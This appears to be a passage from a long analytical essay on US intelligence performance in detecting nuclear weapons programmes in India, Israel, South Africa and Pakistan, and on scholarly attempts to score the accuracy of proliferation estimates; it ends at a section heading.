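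CBS News quoted an official as saying that imagery specialists' first impression after the tests was that the recent activity had looked routine. This supports Jeremiah's view, though the specialists also had an interest in saying so. When a reporter suggested that there had been "very strong indications" of a test, Jeremiah disagreed, saying that there had been indications but that India's public statements pointed the other way. This fits his criticism of the agencies only if he meant that they should have watched more closely, not that they had missed obvious proof.

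His remark that one analyst was regularly assigned to "the task" is harder to interpret, because he was answering a question about who was on duty during the test and didn't say exactly what the task was. The CIA's centre for work on weapons proliferation had more than 100 analysts, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US Intelligence Failure Shows Need For Reform*. If only one person was following the Indian site, that was because of the agency's priorities rather than a shortage of people. Jeremiah compared such decisions to choosing where to send a limited number of aircraft carriers, but one or two more analysts for a few weeks would have been much easier to find than another carrier.

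The satellites also took more pictures than interpreters could keep up with. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Diamond that many were taken for the archive and that interpreters did not look at all of them straight away. Best notes that it is easier to get money for expensive satellites than for people to study their pictures. The United States was spending about $26.7 billion on intelligence that year, and moving a little of that from satellites to analysts would probably have helped.

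### A colossal failure?

Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, had read the classified report and gave a harsher account of it. In the committee's press release *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998), he quoted Jeremiah as calling the shortcomings "chronic" and "manifestations of broad strategic shortcomings". Neither phrase appears in the transcript of the press conference. Shelby also wrote that the report described a disturbing pattern of complacency, but he did not put "complacency" in quotation marks. When a reporter suggested to Jeremiah that there had been complacency, he replied, "I don't think that is fair", and said there had been plenty of reporting on India's nuclear programme.

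Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Shelby's committee had been raising the same management problems with the director of central intelligence year after year, since before Tenet took the post, and the report supported its case. Jeremiah was speaking at the CIA's headquarters about an inquiry Tenet had commissioned. The quoted words suggest that Jeremiah was more critical in private than in public, but not that he thought the agencies had ignored India.

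They also judged the seriousness of the failure differently. Shelby called it colossal because the agencies had missed an event important enough to start a nuclear arms race in South Asia. Jeremiah compared it with the bombings of American forces in Beirut in 1983 and at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia in 1996, and pointed out that this time nobody had died. Tenet later agreed that it was a failure but wrote that "colossal is in the eye of the beholder".

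A failure to predict an event is better judged by how much a warning would have changed than by how important the event was. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that with adequate warning the United States might have persuaded India not to test, as it had after earlier warnings. Jeremiah gave his "personal opinion" that the United States could not have done so.

Jeremiah was probably right. The United States had twice objected to testing that spring, through Richardson and Berger, and the embassy had concluded in 1996 that American arguments wouldn't change Vajpayee's mind. A photograph of the shafts would have shown him that he had been caught, but it wouldn't have given him a new reason to stop. It might even have made him bring the tests forward. Still, a protest would have taken little effort, and even a small chance of stopping five nuclear tests is worth a good deal.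 The agencies' failure was serious because it lost that chance, but the chance was small, so the failure did much less damage than the tests themselves.

### The two Indian post-mortems

Richelson saw a resemblance between the official explanations for the surprises of 1974 and 1998. They resemble each other most closely on priorities and photographs, and least on India's intentions.

| Problem | 1974 review | 1998 review |
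|---|---|---|
| Priority | India's nuclear programme ranked low, and nobody felt any urgency | India's nuclear programme competed poorly with rogue states |
| Photographs | Analysts requested pictures but did not ask interpreters to examine them | The agencies collected more pictures than they could examine |
| Coordination | Each office assumed another was looking for hard evidence | Too few officials had authority across the agencies |
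| Human sources | The follow-up stressed their importance | Human sources were "seriously limited" |
| Intentions | Analysts concentrated on capability and hedged about intentions | Analysts assumed that Indian leaders would reason as Americans would |
| Policymakers | Their lack of interest may have influenced the agencies | They opposed a test but shared the agencies' assumptions |

The analysts' work on India's intentions was worse in 1998 than in 1972. In 1972 they put odds on a test and explained why Indira Gandhi might want one, and the Intelligence Community Staff still criticised the agencies' work on intentions. In April 1998 they barely discussed the subject, even though they had a published promise to work from.

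Policymakers had also become more interested. Kissinger left the 1972 study of a possible Indian test on his desk, while Clinton's officials raised the subject with India within weeks of its election. But their interest evidently didn't reach the people who decided how many analysts should study Pokhran. Jeremiah said senior officials just below Tenet should have stepped in earlier without waiting for instructions.

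Some of the similarity may come from the way such reviews work. Almost any large organisation has too few people, poor coordination and conflicting priorities, so an inquiry that looks for these problems will find them whether or not they caused the failure. Bad organisation also can't be the whole explanation for the surprise, because the same agencies, organised in much the same way, had detected India's preparations in 1995 and went on to detect Pakistan's in May 1998.

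India concealed its preparations much better in 1998 than in 1995, and everyone expected Pakistan to test. This suggests that the agencies could cope with their usual disorder when the signs were easy to see or when they were looking hard for them. In spring 1998 the signs of an Indian test were hard to see, and few people were looking. Jeremiah blamed American failings and Indian secrecy about equally, which fits this fairly well. The two can't be separated precisely, because India would have needed better concealment to succeed if more analysts had been working on the problem.

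### What became of the recommendations

In his *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), issued on 2 June, Tenet accepted all the recommendations and called carrying them out his highest priority. He asked Joan Dempsey, his new deputy for managing the agencies as a group, to draw up a plan for each recommendation. He then appointed two assistant directors, John Gannon to coordinate analysis across the agencies and Charlie Allen to coordinate collection. This addressed Jeremiah's complaint that nobody below Tenet and his deputy could coordinate work across the agencies.

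But Congress had created both jobs in October 1996, nineteen months before the tests. They stayed empty partly because the Clinton administration objected to requiring Senate confirmation, and partly because the director had resigned and Tenet didn't take over until July 1997. The tests pushed the government to carry out a reform that was already law. Even then, the assistant directors had limited authority. Best points out that the Defense Department controlled the budgets of the agencies that ran the satellites and intercepted signals, and that military commanders' needs heavily influenced those agencies' work.

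Two years later Gannon's office published the National Intelligence Production Board's *Strategic Investment Plan for Intelligence Community Analysis* (2000), which took up several of Jeremiah's ideas. The board planned to increase the number of outside experts in one of its programmes by a third. It also wanted a larger warning staff that would regularly organise competing analyses of important questions, and enough spare posts for a tenth of analysts to be in training at any time.

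Jeremiah had told the agencies to read more of what they collected, but for the time being they expected to have less money for doing so. The board reported that the number of analysts had fallen dramatically since 1990 and would rise only modestly up to 2007. Spending on analysis had declined through the 1990s and would keep falling in real terms for another five years. The board warned that the risk of surprises would grow without more investment.

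In 2005 a presidential commission investigated why American intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Analysis*, a chapter of its report, listed the Jeremiah report, which it dated to 1999, among earlier reviews that had found poor coordination and a reluctance to share information. The commission concluded that many of the problems it had found were decades old and remained "largely unresolved". It blamed institutional resistance, the secrecy of the work and a lack of political will.

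The commission also found that no single person or office was responsible for getting the most pressing intelligence questions right, and proposed a "mission manager" for each. Thirty-one years earlier, reviewers of the intelligence on India's first test had complained that everyone thought the job belonged to the "other guy".

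## Watching for a turn that no test announces: Israel, South Africa and Pakistan

After India's tests on 11 May 1998, there was no doubt that it had crossed the nuclear threshold, and reviewers could work backwards from a known date. Other states have crossed it more quietly. Israel has never announced a test or admitted to having nuclear weapons. South Africa disclosed its bombs in 1993, after destroying them. Pakistan did test, but more than a decade after its president had said the country could build a bomb whenever it wished.

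When no test shows that a state has turned to nuclear weapons, a missing warning can have three different causes. An intelligence service may not know what the state is doing, because it has collected too little or the state has hidden too much. It may have the evidence but fail to draw the conclusion. Or officials may avoid the conclusion because it would have unwelcome consequences under a law or for an alliance. More satellites would help only if the service lacks evidence.

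### The clues about Dimona

Israel began building a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, in early 1958. France supplied it under a secret agreement signed in October 1957. Israel was also openly building a much smaller research reactor at Soreq, a gift from the United States. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, argue that Soreq was meant partly as camouflage. It worked well, because Americans who heard about an Israeli reactor could assume it was the one at Soreq.

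In April 1958, at the State Department's request, a diplomat at the US embassy in Tel Aviv asked David Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, about reports of French nuclear help. Bergmann denied that France was supplying uranium but mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor" within two years or so. American analysts mistakenly took this to be the reactor at Soreq. The department filed the embassy's report under research and development, where nobody tracking nuclear energy was likely to look.

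A better clue came in June 1959, when Norwegian officials told the US Atomic Energy Commission that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water. A heavy-water reactor can run on unenriched uranium and is good at making plutonium. Soreq used ordinary water, so the sale pointed to a second reactor. The US embassy in Oslo sent Washington a memo, but it did not get past mid-level officials. Senior officials and the CIA did not see the memo until December 1960, although the CIA had heard of the sale some months earlier.

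Also in mid-1959, secret sources reported on the site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the report because other information in it was "demonstrably untrue", according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. Such errors are a fair reason to doubt a report, but the site it describes is still worth checking.

In July 1960 an employee of the company installing the Soreq reactor told the US embassy that the French were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The CIA drew up technical questions, and the State Department sent them out in October with only routine priority. A French atomic energy official replied that his commission was not helping Israel build a "power reactor". This was technically true, because the reactor, at Dimona, was not designed to generate electricity.

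Israeli officials gave Americans a series of explanations for the site. In the best-known one, Addy Cohen of the Treasury Ministry told the US ambassador during a helicopter trip in September 1960 that it was a textile plant. Cohen said in 2015 that he had improvised this, though in December 1960 he had called it "our story at the time". Others said it was a metallurgical laboratory, a weather station, part of a new university or an agricultural experiment station. One official said it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

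Any one of the civilian stories might have been believable, but they could not all be true of the same building site, and an office that kept a list of them would have noticed the contradiction. Murat Williams, the embassy's former deputy chief, did compile a list of the replies, but not until January 1961, when everyone knew about the reactor.

Some of the best evidence came from Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer who visited Israel in November 1960 as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its public programme needed. One scientist also mentioned, to the distress of Gomberg's guide, that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. On 8 December a special estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the project.

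### The 1961 post-mortem

The agencies' governing board ordered a review five days later. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence. The committee found that parts of the government had held revealing information since April 1958, and that the agencies might have understood the project at least a year sooner.

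That year would have mattered less than it sounds. Cohen and Burr think that early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. Norway was the better target because its producer, Norsk Hydro, was the only available source of heavy water outside the United States. But Norway and Israel signed their agreement in February 1959. If an analyst had understood Bergmann's remark in April 1958, the United States would have had ten months to stop the sale. By late 1959, when the committee thought an analyst could have worked it out, the United States could only have pressed Norway to use its right to inspect.

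A misfiled report and a mislaid memo explain most of the delay, but several people have suspected that some Americans did not want to know. Dino Brugioni, who studied aerial photographs for the CIA, said that U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavations in 1958 and that his office had judged the site probably nuclear. His director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. John Hadden, later the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv, believed that sympathetic officials had held back information. The post-mortem does not mention the U-2, so it can't settle the matter, but Eisenhower's silence is weak evidence of a policy of ignoring the site.

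Policy did shape what happened next. Eisenhower's officials were angry in private but mild towards Israel. With only weeks left in office, they asked for explanations and inspections and left the rest to John F. Kennedy.

### What the inspectors did not find

The discovery of the reactor did not show whether Dimona also had a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, which was the most important question.

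On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee reported that the project did include one. The report became public only in 2024. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) calls it the only known American intelligence report to state this correctly and without qualification. When Eisenhower's science adviser expressed doubt at a meeting on 19 December, John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, answered that it made no sense for Israel to do only part of the job.

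McCone was right, but every later estimate until at least 1967 treated the separation plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, find this a mystery and suggest that very few people may have known of the original finding. The finding may instead have lost influence because the committee had not explained its reasoning, which left later analysts with little to weigh against new evidence.

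The new evidence came from inspections by American scientists, who visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, mostly because Kennedy had insisted on regular visits. The first team was "satisfied that nothing was concealed", according to a memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration*. Haaretz reports that the January 1964 visit lasted about eleven hours and that the team believed afterwards it had inspected "all significant facilities".

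It had missed an underground separation plant six storeys deep. Israel finished the plant by 1965 and was making weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. Staff at Dimona spent weeks preparing for each visit, to hide the plant and make the rest of the site look like a research centre.

The inspectors were reasonably careful. In 1966, according to part of their report published by the National Security Archive, they chose buildings at random, visited almost all of them and checked the Israeli fuel records. But choosing from the visible buildings could not lead them to an underground plant. They also reasoned that French technicians, who knew the site well, would have made cheating harder, although the French had designed the separation plant. The team allowed for a "bare possibility" that Israel had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium in the previous year, which is less than half of what the International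 Atomic Energy Agency assumes a first bomb would need. It recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant.

A few people judged better without inspecting anything. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israelis in January 1965 and told American diplomats he was nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project (National Security Archive, *Duplicity and Self-Deception*, 2020). Most of the Johnson administration thought otherwise.

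In February 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that Dimona had a separation plant or was about to finish one, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Thomas Hughes, who headed State Department intelligence, doubted the timing but asked that the next inspectors look into the claims. The inspectors went in late April and reported that no separation plant existed or was under construction. It isn't known whether anyone had told them about the claims. About a month after the inspection, as war approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices, almost exactly as the sources had said it could.

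Hughes's request was sensible but could not have settled much, because the inspectors would have used the same method that had failed before. If a visit can't find an underground plant, eight visits are no more reassuring than one. The sources' report was new information of a different kind, so it deserved more weight than another inspection that found nothing.

In 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly agreed with Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, to accept Israel's undeclared nuclear status as long as it remained secret. After that, an American official who asked directly whether Israel had the bomb would have revived a problem Nixon had just settled.

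Other governments had no part in the agreement but still struggled to assess Israel's nuclear status. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* compares several of their estimates. British analysts wrote in 1973 that they could not ignore the possibility that Israel could quickly produce a few weapons. The West German service told its government in 1985 that it had not yet found proof. East German military intelligence said in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but the country's security ministry did not believe it. The West Germans were being careful, but Israel would neither test a weapon nor admit to having one, so an estimate of the probability would have served their government better than waiting for proof.

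### South Africa's enrichment plant

South Africa had a commercial cover for enriching uranium. It had more than 250,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground, and in July 1970 its prime minister, John Vorster, announced a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, a step towards selling finished reactor fuel. He offered to accept international inspection if it did not expose the new enrichment process. Protecting a commercial invention gave the government a respectable reason for secrecy.

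American analysts were still trying to work out what the process was five years after Vorster's announcement, as the documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) show. In September 1976 a South African atomic energy official said the country was going to have to make an atom bomb. The CIA noted that several well-informed South Africans had said similar things, but it found no convincing evidence of a weapons programme and suggested the remarks might be aimed at foreigners.

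The best argument that South Africa wanted more than reactor fuel was the size of its enrichment plant at Valindaba, which made more sense as a source of bomb material than as a business. *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, a Director of Central Intelligence paper from about April 1978, set out the argument. The plant was much larger than a demonstration required, yet too small to fuel even one of the two power reactors South Africa had ordered. If it made highly enriched uranium instead, it could produce several hundred kilograms a year, and the country's only known user of that material was a research reactor that needed far less.

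The estimate of several hundred kilograms was much too high. South Africa's six bombs used roughly 55 kilograms each, or about 330 in all, and took a decade to build. But the argument about scale holds even if the true output was a tenth of the estimate. The analysts had found deliberate latency but not a turn to weapons. They wrote that nobody could deduce from the plant alone that South Africa planned to use its capability, and that wanting the option might be motive enough.

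### A test site that Moscow found first

On 6 August 1977 a Soviet representative delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Jimmy Carter. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Brezhnev said the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging.

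Washington was unprepared for the Soviet claim. On 10 August the acting secretary of state forwarded a draft reply saying that the United States had "no evidence" that South Africa was developing or preparing to test a weapon, and asking for the coordinates of the site (Christopher, 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). Three days later Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, thought it probable that South Africa had built an underground test facility, as the Soviets claimed, but could not say whether a test was imminent.

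American analysts later estimated that construction in the Kalahari Desert had begun in mid-1976, so they had missed it for about a year. The History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the site had two shafts 750 feet deep, and that the Americans appear to have had similar satellite pictures. If so, the same thing had happened with India in 1974, when American satellites photographed the desert but nobody examined the pictures. The request for coordinates suggests that at least the officials drafting the reply did not know where to look.

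Philip Farley, a State Department official, proposed that the United States, preferably with France, ask to inspect the site within days. He reasoned that South Africa would agree only if the site had some other purpose, and that a refusal would justify ending nuclear cooperation. This was better than asking for another assurance, since South Africa had already given one "in absolute terms". Farley was too sure of what agreement would mean, because a host can let inspectors in and still deceive them, as Dimona shows. But two deep shafts are harder to disguise in a week than a research centre is over several years, which is why Farley wanted an answer within days.

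On 18 August the agencies completed a joint assessment, which appears in the State Department's *Interagency Assessment*. They judged that South Africa would go through the stages of a weapons programme, including an eventual test, and that domestic politics mattered more to its leaders than foreign disapproval. South Africa did build nuclear weapons, as the agencies expected, but it has never admitted to testing one.

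South Africa was less advanced than many officials feared that August. It had only a rudimentary device with no uranium core, according to the Nuclear Museum, and historians think it planned a "dry run" without a nuclear explosion. It cancelled the test under foreign pressure but carried on building bombs, which it could do without the test site.

As with India in 1995, acting on the warning made the programme harder to watch. The pressure probably stopped a test, which was worth doing, but it also closed down the most visible part of the programme. In a March 1983 study, almost certainly based on a human source, the CIA acknowledged that the United States had received no direct intelligence on the weapons work since August 1977.

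The analysts did well with what they had. In October 1984 the CIA believed that South Africa had already stockpiled the parts for several devices. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six and was working on a seventh when it stopped. The main weakness was in collection, and better analysis of the enrichment plants would not have shown how many bombs there were.

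US intelligence analysts remained uncertain about South Africa's programme even after the country gave up its weapons. When South Africa declared its stock of enriched uranium in 1991, the Director of Central Intelligence's proliferation experts suspected that it had left some out. The State Department's analysts replied that the evidence was inconclusive and that the plant had reportedly kept poor records. Richelson finds that no evidence of deception has emerged since. It is hard to confirm that a secret programme has ended, because outsiders don't know how much there was to dismantle.

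### The flash over the South Atlantic

A test does not always settle the question either. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite designed to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. Nuclear explosions in the air produce two flashes because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. In more than forty earlier cases, the same signal had come from a nuclear test.

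Officials at first assumed that this was another nuclear explosion and that South Africa was most likely responsible. An interagency study that December assumed a nuclear explosion, on White House instructions, and considered whether South Africa, Israel or the two together had carried it out. A White House panel of scientists then concluded that there had probably been no explosion and that an object had more likely hit the satellite. A separate panel sponsored by the CIA thought a test was likely, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's description of its report, which was made public in 2016. A senior intelligence official called the White House panel's study a "whitewash" influenced by politics.

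The satellite's record of detecting tests is impressive, but it came from places where governments were known to be testing. A flash over an empty ocean needs more supporting evidence, and American aircraft found no radioactive debris. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and analysts at several nuclear laboratories also disagreed with the White House panel's doubts about a test. A test seems more likely than not, though there is much weaker evidence about who carried it out. State Department analysts noted in 1992 that two considerations counted against South Africa.

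The administration had reasons to prefer a harmless explanation. A discussion paper of October 1979 discussed how disclosure might affect American diplomacy in Africa, nuclear talks with Pretoria and public confidence that anyone could verify a test ban. The paper shows only that officials knew what was at stake. The White House panel could have been honest whether or not its conclusion was right, and its critics had institutional loyalties of their own.

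### Pakistan and the annual certificate

Washington, by contrast, knew a good deal about Pakistan's program. Pakistan began seeking a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. It used nuclear power as its civilian cover, and already had a Canadian-built reactor in Karachi. Its main route to the bomb was enriched uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs home in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan then built a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

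Khan had to buy many of the parts in Europe and North America, and these purchases gave outsiders some of their best evidence. By April 1979, almost twenty years before Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon, the United States was sure enough about the enrichment work to cut off most of its aid to the country.

Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. Congress was worried about the bomb, and in 1985 it made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

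This test was easy to pass, because a state that keeps a bomb in pieces arguably does not possess one, and outsiders might well miss it being assembled. In early 1987 Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told Time magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished. That July, American customs agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy the special steel used in centrifuges, but Reagan still signed the certificate in December.

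Presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device until 1989. In October 1990 George H. W. Bush declined to do so, and aid stopped. By then American officials believed that Pakistan had made the cores for bombs. But Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States also had less to lose by cutting off aid. The timing alone can't show which change led to Bush's decision. Few people who followed the programme thought that the evidence alone explained why aid had continued for so long.

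This was not an intelligence failure. Whether it was a policy failure depends on how much the war in Afghanistan mattered. Reagan's officials could argue that cutting off aid would have lost them the war effort without stopping the bomb. They may have been right about the bomb, since Pakistan continued its programme without the aid after 1990. But they also gave Khan more years to work undisturbed, and he went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

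### A warning that succeeded

Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, and this time American intelligence expected it, having detected the sealing of a shaft. Pakistani politicians were openly debating a reply to India, so analysts knew roughly where and when to look. The work itself was not obviously easier to see than India's had been, because Pakistan had prepared its main site, in a remote mountain in Balochistan, many years earlier.

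The same sign can therefore justify very different estimates, depending on how likely a test already seemed. Suppose a satellite detects activity that is twenty times as likely before a test as at any other time. In early 1998, the chance of an Indian test was perhaps 4 per cent a year, or about a third of 1 per cent a month, and the sighting would have raised the monthly figure only to about 6 per cent. If analysts put the chance of a Pakistani test within a month of India's at 70 per cent, the same sighting would have raised it to 98 per cent.

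Pakistan also had less reason to hide its preparations. India needed secrecy because discovery might have brought pressure not to test. Pakistan was already under that pressure, and President Clinton telephoned its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times. Visible preparations might even have been useful to Sharif if he wanted to bargain for American help.

The success was limited to tactical warning of an explosion, about a decade after Pakistan had become able to build a bomb. It tells us little about how well the same agencies would have detected Pakistan's original turn to nuclear weapons. The warning also didn't stop the tests. Clinton had more than two weeks, the full attention of his government and sanctions to threaten, but for Pakistan none of these outweighed India's tests. This supports Jeremiah's view that earlier warning would probably not have stopped India.

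### Whose failure was it?

An intelligence failure occurs when officials lack a judgment their agencies could reasonably have given them, and a policy failure occurs when they have that judgment but handle it badly. The cases of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan include both kinds, as well as some failures that were neither.

| Episode | What American officials concluded | What the state had done | Main weakness |
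|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1958–60 | No secret reactor until late 1960 | Been building one since early 1958 | Analysis: they did not combine the clues |
| Israel, 1965–67 | No separation plant at Dimona | Finished the plant, made plutonium and assembled devices | Collection, beaten by deception; then analysis |
| Israel, after 1969 | Avoided the question in public | Kept an undeclared arsenal | Policy |
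| South Africa, August 1977 | "No evidence", then a probable test site | Dug shafts but had no uranium core | Collection |
| South Africa, 1984 | Parts for several devices | Begun building what became six bombs | Collection, though the judgment was sound |
| Pakistan, 1985–89 | No assembled device, so aid could continue | Gained the ability to build a bomb | Policy |
| Pakistan, May 1998 | A test within hours | Prepared to test the next day | None in the warning |

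Unwillingness to reach a conclusion is the hardest of these to prove, because officials seldom write it down. One sign of it is wording that is accurate but leaves out what matters. Some months after its first message, Moscow raised South Africa again. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* gives Washington's reply, which was that its information did not lead it to conclude that South Africa was breaking its promise not to produce or test a nuclear explosive. Around the same time, Washington's own analysts judged that South Africa's leaders were "almost certainly" pursuing the option to build weapons. Both statements can be true, since an option is not a weapon, but someone who read only the first would have been much less worried.

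Officials can reasonably demand strong evidence before taking a step with serious drawbacks. If they thought Pakistan was 70 per cent likely to have a bomb, they could reasonably have continued the aid because they believed the Afghan war mattered more. But the drawbacks of ending the aid should have affected their decision, not their estimate of whether Pakistan had a bomb. The annual certificate made the decision and the estimate hard to separate. The president could continue the aid only by signing a statement about the bomb, so anyone who wanted to help the Afghans had a reason to find the evidence incomplete.

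## Setting the alarm: how often nuclear warnings are right

Post-mortems are written after surprises, so a history based on them makes intelligence services look worse than they are. Measuring how often nuclear warnings are right requires scoring ordinary judgments as well as famous mistakes.

Abbot Smith, who helped produce national intelligence estimates at the CIA, once tried to work out how often all the estimates were right and gave up. As Smith explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, those written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to deserve credit. Nobody could check many of the harder ones, such as a forecast of how Moscow would react to an American move that never came, and others were only claims that something was "possible". A correct warning would also look wrong if it led the government to prevent the event.

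These objections are weaker when the question is narrow and somebody eventually learns the answer. Historians now know fairly well which countries tried to build nuclear weapons, and roughly when.

### Scoring the early estimates

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored seven American estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons, written between 1957 and 1966. He tested 199 statements about other countries' intentions and set aside another 54 as too vague to test. He counted a statement as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened by the deadline, usually ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it didn't.

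Close to 80 per cent of the statements were correct, but accuracy rose sharply between the late 1950s and the 1960s. According to the figures in Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, analysts got 21 of 43 statements right in 1957–58 and 135 of 156 in 1960–66. False alarms made up 18 of the 22 errors in the first period but only 8 of the 21 in the second, when the other 13 were misses.

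Smith would have wanted to know how many of these were easy. One check is to compare the analysts with a forecaster who answered "no" to every question. That forecaster would have scored 58 per cent in 1957–58, better than the analysts did, and 64 per cent in the 1960s, when the analysts scored 87. By this measure, only the later estimates contained real knowledge.

Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. Their accuracy improved mainly on the countries they had made priority targets by 1958, where it rose by about 70 percentage points after adjusting for alliances, rivalries and similar factors. On other countries it rose by about 14 points, which could be chance.

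Neither spy satellites nor new staff, the obvious rival explanations, can explain much of the improvement. The American satellites began flying in 1959, but they photographed the nuclear programmes of China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the estimates improved mainly for Japan and European allies. The board in charge of the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958, yet accuracy rose from 56 to 92 per cent between those two years.

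Better political reporting is a more plausible explanation. An internal review of the 1958 estimate criticized how little reporting there was on the politics of nuclear decisions, and the State Department asked its missions for more. Most of the countries were allies, where many American officials were posted and could ask about nuclear plans directly. By 1960 analysts could write with confidence that neither West Germany nor Sweden planned to build nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that closer attention improves estimates, but the lesson is easiest to apply to friendly governments that are willing to talk.

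India was not that kind of target, yet the analysts got 15 of their 18 statements about it right, or 83 per cent. That record is compatible with the surprises of 1974 and 1998. The sample is small, and even if the statements were independent of each other, which they weren't, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. The sample also stops in 1966. And because Miller's test uses a ten-year deadline, a service could get every forecast right without knowing the year of any explosion, and so still be surprised by each one.

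### Why the counts disagree

Other scholars have reviewed much the same documents and taken a gloomier view of their accuracy. Jonas Schneider's *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2020) examined all twelve declassified American assessments of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991 and found that none got every country right. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out.

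Much of the disagreement arises because Miller and Schneider count different things. Suppose an estimate covers 20 countries and predicts that three will build a bomb, but only one does. Miller would count the estimate as right about 18 of the 20 countries, or 90 per cent. Schneider would find that it predicted three times as many new nuclear states as there were. This is probably why they differ over the estimate of December 1974, which Miller scores at 89 per cent and Schneider considers alarmist. Miller's figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a statement about one country, and Schneider's for planning for a world with many more nuclear powers.

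They also cover different years. Schneider agrees that the estimates of the 1960s were fairly accurate, and finds that three of the five were slightly too low. He bases his argument that estimates were alarmist on the 1950s and the years from 1974 onward, most of which fall outside Miller's main sample.

The definition of a nuclear weapon state also matters, above all for India. Schneider counts the 1964 and 1966 estimates as wrong because they predicted that India would soon build the bomb, and he thinks India did not intend to deploy an arsenal. But India exploded a device in 1974, within ten years of both estimates, so anyone who counts that explosion as crossing the threshold would call the same forecasts good. Miller's overall score fell to 75 per cent when he took the dates at which countries pursued weapons from Schneider's source instead of his original one.

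Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied how well American intelligence had judged the progress of known weapons programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference paper behind their 2014 article, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated it or got it right, mainly for policy reasons. The sample contains only states that tried, which are the harder cases, and leaves out the many countries that analysts correctly said were not trying. The finding is therefore compatible with a high accuracy rate across all countries.

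Alex Bollfrass (2018) reports nearly the opposite in a summary of his archival research on the website Good Authority. He compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

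The score is high partly because Bollfrass included judgments about past and current activities as well as forecasts, and it is easier to say what a country is doing than what it will do in ten years. The ten-to-one ratio is harder to reconcile with Montgomery and Mount, since both studies deal with how far programmes had progressed. The 1960s errors in Miller's data lean the same way as Bollfrass's, but only by 13 to 8. Brookings' *Predicting proliferation*, a 2009 survey by Moeed Yusuf, included forecasts by outside experts as well as officials, and Schneider cites it as evidence of overestimation. Neither ratio can be treated as a general rule about intelligence until someone scores the same documents by both methods.

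| Study | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | 199 statements on countries' intentions, 1957–66 | Close to 80% right; false alarms dominate early, misses later |
| Schneider | 12 worldwide assessments as wholes, 1957–91 | 8 much too high, 3 slightly too low, 1 even |
| *Misunderestimation* | Judgments of 16 states that tried to build weapons | Progress overestimated most often |
| Bollfrass | Cold War estimates by four countries' services | US and British over 90% right; underestimates ten times as common since the 1960s |

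Smith's worry about self-defeating warnings applies to all of this. If a forecast that Taiwan would build a bomb led Washington to prevent it, the forecast would look alarmist only because Washington had acted on it. Schneider says he allowed for this and that his results stayed the same. It's hard to be sure any adjustment is complete, because nobody can observe what Taiwan would have done without the pressure.

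### Capability standing in for intention

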